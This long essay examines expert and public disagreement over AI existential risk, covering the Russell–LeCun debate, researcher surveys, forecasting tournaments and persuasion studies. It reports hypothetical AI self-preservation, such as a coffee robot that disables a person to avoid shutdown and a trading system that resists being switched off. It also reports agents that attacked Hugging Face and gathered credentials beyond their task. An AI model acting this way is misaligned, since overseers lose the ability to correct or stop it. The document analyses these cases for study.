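Elliot Olds, a commenter, began by raising instrumental convergence, with the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, which would resist being shut down because it could not trade afterwards. Russell added his coffee robot, this time as a Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that chooses actions to earn rewards. The robot earns a reward only for fetching coffee. A person might switch it off, and it has a button that would switch off the person. Russell said the best solution always includes pressing the button.

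Bengio asked LeCun to respond, and LeCun gave five reasons for not worrying:

1. Once the robot has delivered the coffee, it has no further reason to preserve itself.
2. Only someone "unbelievably stupid" would give a super-intelligent machine open-ended objectives without safeguards.
3. Competent designers would include a way to correct the objective later, as education and laws do for people.
4. Any machine is open to physical attack, and even a virus can kill something far more intelligent than itself.
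5. A second machine, built only to neutralise the first, would win if it had similar computing power, because specialised machines beat general ones.

The first reason holds for jobs that end, but Olds's trading system would never finish. The fifth reason requires a reliable defender, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were not reliable.

Zador instead challenged Russell's mathematics. He asked why switching off the person should be the best solution, when people might retaliate or build robots to protect themselves. He added that a robot powerful enough to ignore retaliation could just put a force field around its off switch. Russell replied that he also wants to prevent machines that nobody can switch off.

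Zador was right that the result depends on the risks. Suppose that if the robot leaves people alone, there is a 10 percent chance they will switch it off before it fetches the coffee. If attacking them carries a 20 percent chance that they destroy it first, the robot does better to leave them alone. If that chance is only 2 percent, it does better to attack. Retaliation therefore deters weak machines more than strong ones, and the dispute is about strong ones.

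LeCun then compared Russell's robot to a car without brakes, which would certainly kill people but nobody would be stupid enough to build. Francesca Rossi, an AI researcher at IBM, asked why anyone would build machines that don't share human values. Russell answered that engineers do so "all the time", and gave the example of social media software that selects whatever people are most likely to click on. LeCun, who then worked for Facebook, said that the company had stopped maximising clicks several years earlier and stopped using time spent in the app about two years earlier. He meant this as evidence that people correct their mistakes. Russell thought it proved his point, since a capable company had put the wrong objective into a system that billions of people used.

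Facebook's experience supports both Russell and LeCun, because the company chose a bad objective but was able to change it. LeCun agreed that nobody can predict all the consequences of an objective and that people must be able to update it. He thought they still disagreed about the risk of accidentally building a machine that was both powerful enough to threaten humanity and impossible to correct. He considered this very unlikely, and said that existential threats "have to be explicitly designed as such". Russell offered climate change as a counterexample, because nobody had designed fossil-fuel companies to endanger humanity.

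Bengio, acting as moderator, suggested that LeCun and Zador might be satisfied with a 99.9 percent chance of solving the problem, while Russell was not. With about eight billion people alive, a 0.1 percent chance of extinction means eight million expected deaths, so two people could agree on the probability and still disagree about whether to worry. But differences in values probably explain little of the wider dispute. *Why They Disagree* (2025), an analysis of arguments about AI on Lex Fridman's podcast, found that the two sides differ mainly in what they expect AI to do and why, rather than in their morals.

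Bengio's position at the time was moderate. He thought it was "not clear" that people could solve the problem but reasonable to hope so, and he did not expect such machines soon. In his last comment, he argued that as companies and machines become more powerful, they can exploit flaws in their objectives more easily, the damage grows, and people have less time to notice and correct the mistake. LeCun had not answered this difficulty.

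### LeCun after the Hugging Face attack

One of LeCun's better points in 2019 was that essentially no AI system was autonomous. Engineers trained a system in advance, and it then did its job without inventing new strategies in the real world. That is no longer true, since nobody at OpenAI had planned the methods its agents used against Hugging Face.

LeCun told Forlini that he had "zero concerns" about such incidents. "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," he said, and he blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments in which companies test their systems. Constantin (2026) reports in *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* that LeCun also thought many AI laboratories lack a basic grasp of cybersecurity.

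LeCun was largely right about the sandboxes. But OpenAI did not ask its agents to attack Hugging Face, and some of them recognised that they shouldn't. If LeCun meant that the agents were pursuing the score OpenAI had set them, Russell could agree, since he has been warning about this.

The diagnosis also weakens LeCun's 2019 argument that designers would have to be incompetent to leave out basic safeguards, because he now says that many leading laboratories are incompetent at security. He can still argue that today's models are too limited to cause a catastrophe and that engineers will learn from these failures, as they did when early jetliners lost their wings. Learning from failures would be enough if every failure left people able to do so.

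Like LeCun, Michael I. Jordan, a machine learning pioneer at Berkeley and in Paris, is a sceptic. He told Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, that superintelligence is science fiction and that OpenAI had run "rather stupid experiments". As Jordan describes it, Hinton's argument is that scientists have worked out how the brain works, can reproduce it in silicon, and can combine what many copies learn until the result is superintelligent. Jordan finds none of these steps credible. But Hinton thinks digital networks may learn differently from the brain, and better, and training routinely combines what copies learn. Jordan's doubt applies better to the last step, from shared learning to superintelligence. He was gentler about Bengio, his former postdoctoral researcher, and credited him with working directly on safety.

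### What to do when equally qualified experts disagree

Some philosophers think that when two equally capable and well-informed people disagree, a third person should give their opinions equal weight. This is harder than it sounds when the opinions are probabilities. Suppose Hinton's estimate is 15 percent and LeCun's is 0.01 percent (an illustrative figure, since he only says that he isn't worried). Their average is 7.5 percent. But a listener could also take the geometric mean of the odds, which multiplies the two odds together and takes the square root:

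√(0.1765 × 0.0001) ≈ 0.0042, or a probability of about 0.4 percent

The geometric mean and the ordinary average of the two estimates differ by a factor of 18. The geometric mean makes sense if both men are making rough measurements of the same thing. The ordinary average makes sense if one of them is right about AI and the listener can't tell which, because the risk is then equally likely to be 15 percent or almost nothing. The second case fits this dispute better. A listener would need to be about 93 percent sure that LeCun is right to bring the estimate below 1 percent.

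This calculation assumes that Hinton's 15 percent is a sound estimate if his general picture is correct, although he calls his own numbers guesses. A listener who already has a considered opinion should also be swayed less than one who has none. Still, the calculation shows that expert disagreement is a poor reason to ignore a possible catastrophe, because a good part of the risk remains after the disagreement is taken into account.

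LeCun and his opponents are not equally qualified on every part of the question. Hinton, Bengio and LeCun are equally qualified to judge how far present training methods can go, so a listener has little reason besides their records to prefer one of them. Russell has done the most research of the four on whether a capable machine would resist correction. None of them has special knowledge of whether companies will take obvious precautions, but LeCun's optimism depends heavily on their doing so, and the events of 2026 are evidence against him.

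### Etzioni's poll of senior researchers

Three laureates are too few to show what the field thinks. In March 2016 Oren Etzioni, then head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to find out by polling 193 fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI). The association chooses its fellows for significant work over many years, so they were close to the pioneers in standing. Etzioni had a single question. He quoted Nick Bostrom's definition of superintelligence, an intellect much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field, and asked when "we will achieve" it. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the answers of the 80 fellows who replied:

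| When superintelligence will arrive | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In the next 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni reported this under the headline that experts do not think superintelligent AI is a threat to humanity. He reasoned that anything more than 25 years away is beyond the foreseeable horizon.

Russell was one of the fellows who had answered "more than 25 years". In MIT Technology Review's *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence*, he and Allan Dafoe, a political scientist then at Yale, objected that Etzioni had never asked the fellows about a threat. They wrote that by the same logic people should ignore the catastrophic risks of climate change, and that Etzioni could equally have announced that 75 percent of experts think superintelligence is inevitable. In his response,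 Etzioni defended his poll as useful data and apologised for quoting a fellow who had compared Bostrom to Donald Trump, but he did not explain how a predicted date could measure worry. Dafoe and Russell were right that it could not, since Russell had been warning the public for two years when he gave his own answer.

Dafoe and Russell preferred an earlier survey. In 2012 and 2013, Bostrom and Müller wrote to the 100 most-cited people in AI (*Future progress in artificial intelligence*, 2025). According to Dafoe and Russell, more than half of those who replied gave at least a 15 percent chance that human-level AI would be bad or extremely bad for humanity. That figure combines existential catastrophe with outcomes that are merely bad on balance, so it is less alarming than it sounds. On average, the most-cited researchers gave existential catastrophe alone an 8 percent chance, members of the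 Greek AI association gave it 6 percent, and people at conferences on human-level AI gave it 24 percent.

This is the closest thing to a breakdown of worry by eminence, but only 29 of the 100 replied. None of the large surveys since then seems to have published estimates of extinction risk by seniority or number of citations. In 2016 Katja Grace and her colleagues at AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, found that neither seniority nor citations predicted when researchers expected human-level AI. That finding is again about timing, not the level of risk.

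### The survey of 2,778 AI authors

Grace ran a much larger survey in October 2023 and published the results with her colleagues in 2024. They collected addresses for everyone they could find who had recently published at six leading AI venues. According to AI Impacts, about 18,500 of the addresses worked and 2,778 people replied, a response rate of 15 percent.

One question concerned the probability that future AI advances would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Kauk counts 1,321 answers to this question. Other respondents randomly received a version about the next hundred years or one about people's inability to control AI. The median answer was 5 percent for two versions and 10 percent for the third. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) notes that between 37.8 and 51.4 percent of respondents, depending on the question,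 put the chance of an outcome as bad as extinction at 10 percent or more.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the AAAI, was invited to take part but refused. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he argued that such questions promote the idea that AI is an existential threat. Another worry is that people who fear AI were more likely to reply. If half of the respondents put the risk at 5 percent or more, only about 7 or 8 percent of the people Grace contacted are known to hold that view.

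Grace answers the second objection in AI Impacts' *FAQ*. The invitation mentioned only "the future of AI progress", most respondents were offered payment, and about 95 percent of those who started the survey finished it. The best evidence is that respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines, and who are therefore unlikely to be activists, also gave a median estimate of 5 percent. Worried people probably did not produce the result. But this also means that many respondents estimated the risk of extinction without having thought much about it, so their agreement is weak evidence about the risk.

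People may also say "5 percent" when they mean "very unlikely". *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"* (2025) describes a 2023 survey, not aimed at AI researchers, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 percent when people answered in percentages. When they filled in "1 in X" and saw examples of other rare events, the median fell to about 1 in 15 million. Nobody knows how AI researchers would have answered in the second format, but a median of 5 percent is not a precise measurement.

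Grace herself says there is little reason to think the forecasts are highly reliable. She values them mainly because people used to say that nobody working in AI was worried, and her survey shows that this is false. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* supports this, as 77 percent of its much smaller sample said that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

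### Newer surveys with different questions

A larger survey seems at first to contradict Grace's. In 2025 Cian O'Donovan, Jack Stilgoe and colleagues at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers to say in their own words what one thing about AI worried them most. Only 3 percent named existential risk, according to Intelligibberish's *Only 3% of AI Researchers Worry About the Apocalypse* (2026).

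That title misstates the result. Someone who puts the chance of extinction at 5 percent may still worry most about disinformation or unemployment, which look much more likely. The result does show that few researchers share the pioneers' priorities. Grace points out that only 4 percent of the people O'Donovan's team contacted replied, and that the team excluded about 20 percent of the completed answers. As head of the rival survey, she has an interest in the comparison, but a response rate of 4 percent is low.

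Experts also spread their worries widely when they can name several. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 international experts each chose the three kinds of AI risk, out of 24, that concerned them most for 2025 to 2030. If they had chosen at random, about 12.5 percent of them would have picked each risk. Weapons and cyberattacks came first with 26.8 percent, followed by the centralisation of power with 23.5 percent and disinformation with 22.1 percent. None of the five most common choices was called "loss of control", although 21.6 percent chose the closely related "dangerous capabilities". The five-year horizon also favours dangers that already exist.

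The newest survey suggests that researchers' views on policy have moved closer to those of the pioneers. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, November 2026) reported that more than half of the AI researchers surveyed favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced AI. This does not mean that half of them expect extinction, since they may want a slowdown for other reasons, such as concern about jobs or cyberattacks.

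| Survey | What researchers answered | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Etzioni, 2016 | when superintelligence will arrive | 67.5% said in more than 25 years |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | chance of extinction or similar disempowerment | median of 5% or 10% |
| O'Donovan and colleagues, 2025 | their greatest worry about AI | 3% named existential risk |
| Survey reported by Sandle, 2026 | whether to slow or stop the most advanced AI | more than half in favour |

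### Specialists against superforecasters

A tournament in 2022 gave people much more time to think, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on it. The Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit that studies prediction, recruited 170 people, half superforecasters and half specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that they answered 59 questions, first alone and then in separate groups of superforecasters and specialists. The organisers then merged each group of superforecasters with a group of specialists so the two sides could argue before giving their final forecasts.

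The median AI specialist put the chance of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 3 percent, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38 percent. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity, the figures were 12 and 2.1 percent. The two groups still disagreed after months of discussion, even with prizes for good forecasting.

In 2023 the institute tried again with 22 people, chosen because they disagreed strongly. The worried half were all specialists, and most of the sceptics were superforecasters. They spent eight weeks reading each other's arguments and looking for events before 2030 that would change their minds. At the end, the worried group still put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 percent, while the sceptics put it at 0.12 percent.

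One of the most useful events they identified was an independent evaluator finding that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Even learning whether an evaluator would find this was expected to close only about 5 percent of the gap. The agents that attacked Hugging Face gathered access and credentials, but OpenAI's staff shut them down.

The two sides agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 30 percent chance that AI would do severe damage to humanity within the next thousand years, such as a collapse in population or well-being, and the worried group gave 40 percent. Much of their disagreement was therefore about speed. The sceptics thought the world usually changes slowly and people would have time to respond.

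Later events have weakened that view, at least on AI's abilities. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 2.3 percent chance that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and specialists gave 8.6 percent. AI reached it in July 2025. The specialists did somewhat better, though still badly. The institute also found that people who forecast the near future well were no more or less worried about extinction than the others. These results are a reason to trust superforecasters less about the pace of AI, but they don't show which group is right about extinction.

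### How unusual the pioneers are

Hinton's estimate of 10 to 20 percent is higher than the typical AI researcher's but not rare, since more than a third of Grace's respondents gave 10 percent or more. LeCun's lack of worry is also atypical, because half of the respondents gave at least 5 percent. The pioneers who warn of the danger stand out much more for how important they think it is. Bengio has reorganised his career around a problem that 3 percent of researchers in O'Donovan's survey named as their main worry.

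Russell was early in warning that AI might end in disaster, but Hinton and Bengio were not especially early in believing it. In Grace's 2016 survey, the median researcher gave a 5 percent chance to an extremely bad outcome, at a time when Hinton and Bengio both thought the danger remote. The figure was the same in October 2023, five months after Hinton left Google, so his warning had not visibly changed his colleagues' estimates by then.

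Bengio and Russell seem to have been early in calling for a pause, which they did in March 2023. By November 2026, more than half of the researchers in the survey that Sandle reported wanted to slow or stop the most advanced AI. Nobody seems to have asked a comparable group the same question in 2023, so it is uncertain how far opinion has moved or whether the pioneers influenced it.

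## Whether famous scientists' warnings change minds

Hinton's warning had no visible effect on his colleagues' estimates in its first five months. The public knows much less about AI than his colleagues do, so a famous name might influence the public more. The cleanest test would be to show some people a warning under Hinton's name and others the same warning under an unknown researcher's name, then compare how far they change their minds. Nobody seems to have published such an experiment with Hinton, Bengio or Russell. The closest evidence comes from polls, two live events where people gave their opinions before and after, and experiments with other speakers or on other subjects.

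### Polls before and after May 2023

In December 2022, shortly after ChatGPT came out, the Pew Research Center found that 38 percent of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life. By August 2023 the figure was 52 percent, and it was still about half in 2025. Hinton left Google and both open letters appeared between the first two polls, but GPT-4 also came out in that period, and many people talked to a chatbot for the first time. Pew's question also covered every kind of concern, from job losses to bad customer service. The pioneers may have caused some of the 14-point rise, but the polls cannot show how much.

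*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports that when YouGov asked 1,001 American voters in July 2023 about the pioneers' extinction statement of that May, 70 percent agreed with it. There is no earlier figure for comparison, because the statement was new. Only about 40 percent of Harvard undergraduates who saw the same statement in 2024 agreed with it.

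Public opinion seems to have barely moved on the specific fear of losing control of AI. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) found that about 60 percent of people said they were concerned in polls taken between 2023 and 2025. Few of them seem to have thought much more about it. Internet searches for "AI extinction" stayed very low throughout, despite both letters. In a June 2025 survey of about 10,000 people in five countries, respondents ranked AI below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem.

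Trippenbach and colleagues also tested messages on 1,063 people to see which might move them to act. Messages about jobs and children worked best, and those about existential risk came last in every demographic group. The researchers suggest that people avoid thinking about death, underestimate exponential growth, and struggle to relate a machine takeover to their own lives. These explanations come from older psychological research and were not tested in the message study. The team includes campaigners who want the public to demand regulation, so they were looking for what mobilises people. That is different from what people believe, since someone can sincerely agree that preventing extinction should be a global priority and never think about it again.

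### The Munk debate

On 22 June 2023, three weeks after the extinction statement, Bengio and the physicist Max Tegmark debated LeCun and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell in Toronto. The event was one of the Munk Debates, a Canadian series in which the audience votes before and after each debate. The motion was that AI research and development poses an existential threat. At the start, 67 percent of the audience agreed, and 92 percent said they might change their minds.

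LeCun and Mitchell won the debate. Munk Debates' *Artificial Intelligence Debate* (2023) reports a swing of 3 points against the motion, which left about 64 percent in favour. But the voting system failed at the end of the evening, so the organisers collected the second vote by email. If people on one side were keener to reply, that alone could have produced the swing.

Munk Debates (2023) said that only 3 percent of the audience changed their opinions, but the votes give the net change, in which people who switch in opposite directions cancel out. If 9 percent of each side had changed their minds, the supporters would have lost 6 points (9 percent of 67) and gained 3 (9 percent of 33), a net loss of 3. Three times as many people as reported would have switched, and both teams would have been equally persuasive. Judging a debate by its swing favours the side that starts with fewer supporters,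 because it has more people to win over.

Each side also had a Turing Award winner, so audience members inclined to defer to a pioneer could pick either. LeCun accepted that superhuman AI was possible but thought people would keep it under control, and he compared the chance of it destroying humanity to the chance of an asteroid doing so. Mitchell did not expect such AI in the foreseeable future and called the fear ungrounded speculation. The result suggests that a pioneer's warning moves few people when another pioneer is there to contradict it. It is little evidence about the more common case, in which someone sees Hinton interviewed alone.

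### A Harvard audience in 2026

An event at Harvard in March 2026 came closer to that case, though the speaker was not a pioneer. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, talked for about 13 minutes about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for 35 minutes. One of Kestin's objections was that language models may be easier to align than earlier kinds of AI, because they learn from human writing and so may understand human values better. The audience asked questions for another 13 minutes.

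Before and after the event, attendees chose a range for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or something similarly bad if companies developed it largely unimpeded. Of about 180 attendees, 89 answered both times. Their median estimate rose from 50 to 70 percent, but this overstates the change because the options were broad bands and the median moved up by only one, from the 40–60 percent band to the next. The average rose from about 51 to 57 percent, and 54 of the 89 people did not change their answer.

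People who knew least about the subject moved most. The table leaves out one person who had never heard of it.

| How much they had heard before | People | Raised their estimate | Lowered it | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level, by their own account | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

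The bottom row represents two people who changed their minds, too few to show that experts found the talk unconvincing. The rest of the pattern is consistent with the arguments themselves having an effect, since they were new to some listeners and familiar to others. It also fits the simpler explanation that people with weakly held opinions are easier to move in any direction.

The audience had chosen to spend an evening on a book with that title, and their estimates were already far above the median of 5 percent that AI researchers gave to a similar question in 2023. Kestin and Soares acknowledge this, and also that people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even in an anonymous poll. Soares was both the speaker and one of the two researchers who measured the talk's effect. There was no comparison group and no later survey, so nobody knows whether the change lasted. Still,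 newcomers changed their estimates after hearing someone most of them had probably never heard of, so a warning about AI can persuade a willing audience even if the speaker is not a Nobel laureate.

### Whether it matters who is speaking

In 1951 Carl Hovland and Walter Weiss tested whether a trusted source makes an article more persuasive. They gave American students articles on disputed questions, such as whether anyone could yet build an atomic-powered submarine. Some students were told that Robert Oppenheimer had written the submarine article, and others that the same text came from *Pravda*, the Soviet Communist Party's newspaper. Across all the topics, the net share of students who moved towards the article's position was 23 percent when they trusted the source and 7 percent when they did not. Four weeks later the trusted sources had lost their advantage, and the shares were 12 and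 14 percent respectively, apparently because the students remembered the arguments but no longer connected them with the source.

Thirty years later Richard Petty and colleagues showed that the effect depends on how much the listener has at stake. They told students that a university might introduce a difficult final examination. The students heard either strong or weak arguments for the proposal, attributed either to a commission led by a Princeton professor or to a class at a local high school. Students who thought the examination would start the next year, and so affect them, responded mainly to the quality of the arguments, while those who thought it was ten years away responded mainly to the source.

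For most people, extinction from AI is more like the distant examination, so Hinton's name would help get the warning a first hearing. Some of his influence would also be shallow, and people would look harder at his reasons once they felt the danger concerned them.

Both experiments compared a very respectable source with a very poor one, but few warnings about AI come from a source as poor as a high school class. Comparing respectable sources with each other is more realistic. Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, showed 2,142 Americans a short text about AI's effect on the environment. The text was either positive or negative and came from either a scientist or a journalist. Participants then rated that effect from −100 to +100.

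| Text | Change when a scientist delivered it | Change when a journalist delivered it |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| Negative | −28.4 | −30.4 |

Brodeur and colleagues found that the messenger clearly affected only one of the many things they measured, people's preference for an AI-enabled fridge. They cite a similar result from 2019, when researchers tested four kinds of messenger on households choosing a heating system and found that only the content mattered. But the journalist in the AI experiment was reporting scientists' findings, so both groups of readers could feel that the message had scientific support. The experiment suggests that it makes little difference whether people read a scientist's claims directly or in a newspaper. Because the scientist was not famous, it leaves open whether Hinton's name would add anything.

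Recent experiments on the danger of AI itself have varied the message but not who delivers it. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, tested whether describing AI in human terms, for instance by saying that a model "thinks", changes what people believe about it, and found little or no effect. To check that reading could change minds in one sitting, they gave another 97 people extracts from three published articles on catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's potential power with that of nuclear weapons. These readers' views shifted substantially. The check cannot show whether the facts, the alarming tone or the people behind the warnings caused the shift, and the reading experiment in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* has the same limitation.

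In campaign research in July 2026, the consultancy Engagious played scripts about AI risk to groups of American conservatives and liberals, who turned a dial to show how they felt as they listened. The reason the first script gave for worrying about catastrophe was that Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei were worried. According to Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), liberals found this fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the consultants dropped the three names and described the attack on Hugging Face instead. Most participants had not heard of it, many were horrified, and catastrophe no longer seemed far-fetched to them.

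The groups were small, there was no control group, and the consultants had also changed other parts of the script. The three people named were businessmen, whom listeners might suspect of self-interest more readily than they would a retired professor. The contrast is still plausible, because listeners have to trust a famous person to be persuaded by that person's worry, but they can judge for themselves whether a break-in at another company is alarming.

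Survey evidence on how much Americans trust AI scientists, a group that includes the pioneers, is mixed. In a poll by the Future of Life Institute (2025), which had organised the pause letter, AI researchers at universities were among the people Americans trusted most for guidance on AI safety, though one in five respondents trusted nobody. *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* found that Americans think less well of AI scientists than of climate scientists or scientists in general, and that this did not improve between 2024 and 2025. Respondents' strongest concern was that AI would have unintended consequences. People may be more receptive to a scientist who shares that concern than to one who dismisses it, but the survey did not test this.

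Campaigners no longer rely only on eminent scientists. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that by April 2026, groups worried about AI escaping human control were recruiting online video creators, including some who usually covered romance novels. These creators' followers already trust them, and many would never watch a lecture by Hinton.

### Whether converts are more persuasive

Hinton and Bengio have an advantage over Soares because they used to think the danger was remote and changed their minds. In 2019, Benjamin Lyons and colleagues studied a similar convert, Mark Lynas, a British environmentalist who had once torn up genetically modified (GM) crops and later became a prominent supporter of them. The researchers showed Americans one of three versions of a talk by him. In the first he argued for GM crops, in the second he also mentioned that he used to oppose them, and in the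 third he explained what had changed his mind.

People who heard about Lynas's conversion had a more favourable attitude to GM foods afterwards than those who heard the plain argument, according to the University of Pennsylvania, where the research took place. The conversion worked by making his arguments seem stronger, not by making him more credible, although admitting an embarrassing mistake might be expected to make a speaker seem honest.

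Bengio's account of how he changed his mind may work in the same way, since listeners who share his old doubts hear how he gave them up. If the GM result applies to AI, this should persuade people more than just hearing that a Turing Award winner has changed sides. But Lyons and his colleagues measured how strong the arguments seemed, and a good story can make a weak argument seem strong. Also, Lynas was a campaigner, and a scientist who turns against his own invention might gain credibility that Lynas did not.

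### The Matthew effect

Fame may determine which scientists people hear, even if it does little to persuade those already listening. In a 1968 essay, the American sociologist Robert Merton described how famous scientists receive more credit than unknown ones for similar work. He called this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew: "For unto every one that hath shall be given." His evidence came largely from interviews with Nobel laureates by the sociologist Harriet Zuckerman, who he later admitted should have been a co-author of the essay. Laureates told her that when they published with junior colleagues, readers gave them most of the credit, even for work they had hardly contributed to.

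Merton thought the same thing happens with attention. Scientists cannot read everything, so they look first at papers by people they have heard of. This helps a famous scientist's good idea spread quickly, but the same idea can go unread for years if it comes from someone unknown.

An experiment published in 2022 by Jürgen Huber and colleagues shows how strong an effect an author's name can have. They sent expert reviewers a finance paper by the Nobel laureate Vernon Smith and a little-known colleague, Sabiou Inoua, and varied which name the reviewers saw.

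| Name on the paper | Reviewers who recommended rejection |
|---|---|
| Vernon Smith | 23% |
| No name | 48% |
| Sabiou Inoua | 65% |

This kind of comparison, with the same text under a famous name and an obscure one, is missing for AI warnings. It is a reason not to read too much into the experiment on AI and the environment, where readers did not know the scientist. But the reviewers may have taken Smith's name as a sign that the calculations were sound. They were also specialists deciding whether to publish a paper, which is very different from a television audience hearing about extinction.

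Several episodes in the history of AI warnings fit Merton's description. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro described the idea behind instrumental convergence in 2008, and Yudkowsky had been writing about the danger for years before that. Few newspapers paid attention, but when Hinton made much the same argument in 2023, it was news around the world. In 2014, the headline featured Stephen Hawking rather than Russell, who had more relevant knowledge. Jacob Coxon is an exception, because he was almost unknown before his resignation post.

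If warnings get attention because the people giving them are famous, the number of people who have heard a warning is no guide to its quality. But Hinton's fame may also have helped by leading people to consider arguments that Omohundro and Yudkowsky could not get them to read. Those people could then judge the arguments for themselves.

### The complaint about present harms

Some critics think fame also drew public attention to the wrong dangers. Timnit Gebru co-led an AI ethics team at Google until December 2020, when she lost her job in a dispute over a paper on the risks of large language models, including bias and energy use. She says Google fired her; Google said she resigned. Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, helped organise staff protests at Google before leaving in 2019. When Hinton left in 2023 to worldwide attention, Whittaker complained that he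 had not supported Gebru and others who took risks to challenge the company when they were much earlier in their careers than he was.

If Whittaker is right about this, it is a fair criticism of Hinton's conduct. He was one of Google's most eminent scientists in 2020, and his support could have helped. Gebru also sacrificed more by speaking out than he did, since she lost a job in mid-career and he gave one up at 75. These points affect how much moral credit he deserves for his warnings, but not whether AI could escape human control. They also show that reporters treated his resignation as the start of a debate that others had begun years before.

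The critics also object to what Hinton says. Gebru argues that talk of AI as an existential threat treats a tool as if it were responsible for what people and companies do with it. In Disconnect, the technology critic Paris Marx wrote that Hinton's claims could distract people from harms to workers, marginalised groups and the environment. Marx thinks Hinton has fallen for the "ELIZA effect", the tendency to see a mind behind a program's words. The effect is named after a simple 1960s chatbot whose users confided in it. Marx also quotes Emily Bender, a University of Washington linguist who co-wrote Gebru's disputed paper. Bender says that people like Hinton would rather fight an "imaginary sci-fi villain" than examine their own part in present harms.

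The criticism about the ELIZA effect concerns Hinton's claims about understanding, but his argument about control does not depend on those claims. The critics' separate charge of distraction could be correct even if the existential danger is real.

When CNN asked Hinton about such concerns in May 2023, he said they "weren't as existentially serious". He was more careful later that year, telling Rolling Stone that discrimination by AI was already happening and needed urgent attention, but that machines replacing people as the most intelligent beings was the graver threat. He also gave the Canadian senators a list of short-term dangers in 2026, so he takes present harms into account but ranks them lower. Ranking harms by severity does not fully answer his critics, because the most useful topic for a famous scientist's next interview also depends on how likely each harm is and whether anyone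 else is being heard on it.

Others besides Hinton's personal critics made the same complaint. *Big bang, low bar* recounts that in 2023 the editors of the journal Nature urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday when AI already posed risks. Two political scientists at the University of Zurich then tested whether talk of doomsday has the effect the editors feared.

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants in three groups saw five news headlines with short introductions. One group's headlines were about AI as a threat to humanity's existence, another's about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and the third's about AI's benefits. A control group saw no headlines. Everyone then rated the different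 dangers.

The existential headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. They did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. In the second experiment, people who had read them rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, a difference that was borderline significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. In the larger third experiment, they rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference small enough to be chance. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

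This is good evidence against the idea that reading about extinction makes people stop caring about bias or job losses. Gilardi concluded, according to the University of Zurich, that public discussion "shouldn't be 'either-or'". But the experiments tested only part of the critics' complaint. Participants could rate every danger as highly as they liked, whereas an editor with one front page or a foundation with a fixed budget has to choose between them. Participants also read only five headlines in one sitting, which is far less exposure than years of interviews with Hinton. The experiments did not vary who gave the warning, so they cannot show whether a famous scientist distracts people more than an ordinary news story does.

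Trippenbach and colleagues collected search data that give a rough idea of how people reacted outside the laboratory. Searches for "AI regulation" stayed close to zero through the pause letter, the extinction statement and the international AI safety summit that followed in Britain. They rose in late August 2025, when newspapers reported on suicides that families linked to chatbots. A present harm led people to search for rules, after the field's most famous scientists had been warning about extinction for more than two years.

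## How governments have used the warnings

Hinton says he is trying to reach voters more than governments. He told Canadian senators in February 2026 that energy companies got what they wanted from politicians until the public understood that burning carbon changes the climate. He thought only pressure from voters would offset lobbying by big technology companies in the same way. But he, Bengio and Russell have also gone to governments directly, which makes it possible to test two claims about their influence. One is that officials listen to warnings from pioneers that they would otherwise ignore. The other, which is much stronger, is that pioneers determine the outcome of legislative votes.

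### Britain and the Bletchley summit

In March 2023 the British government published a plan for AI that proposed no new laws. On 24 April it announced £100 million for a taskforce on advanced models, a week before the public learned that Hinton had left Google. On 24 May the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, and the official account of the meeting mentioned existential threats. The extinction statement came out six days later. In early June Sunak announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety.

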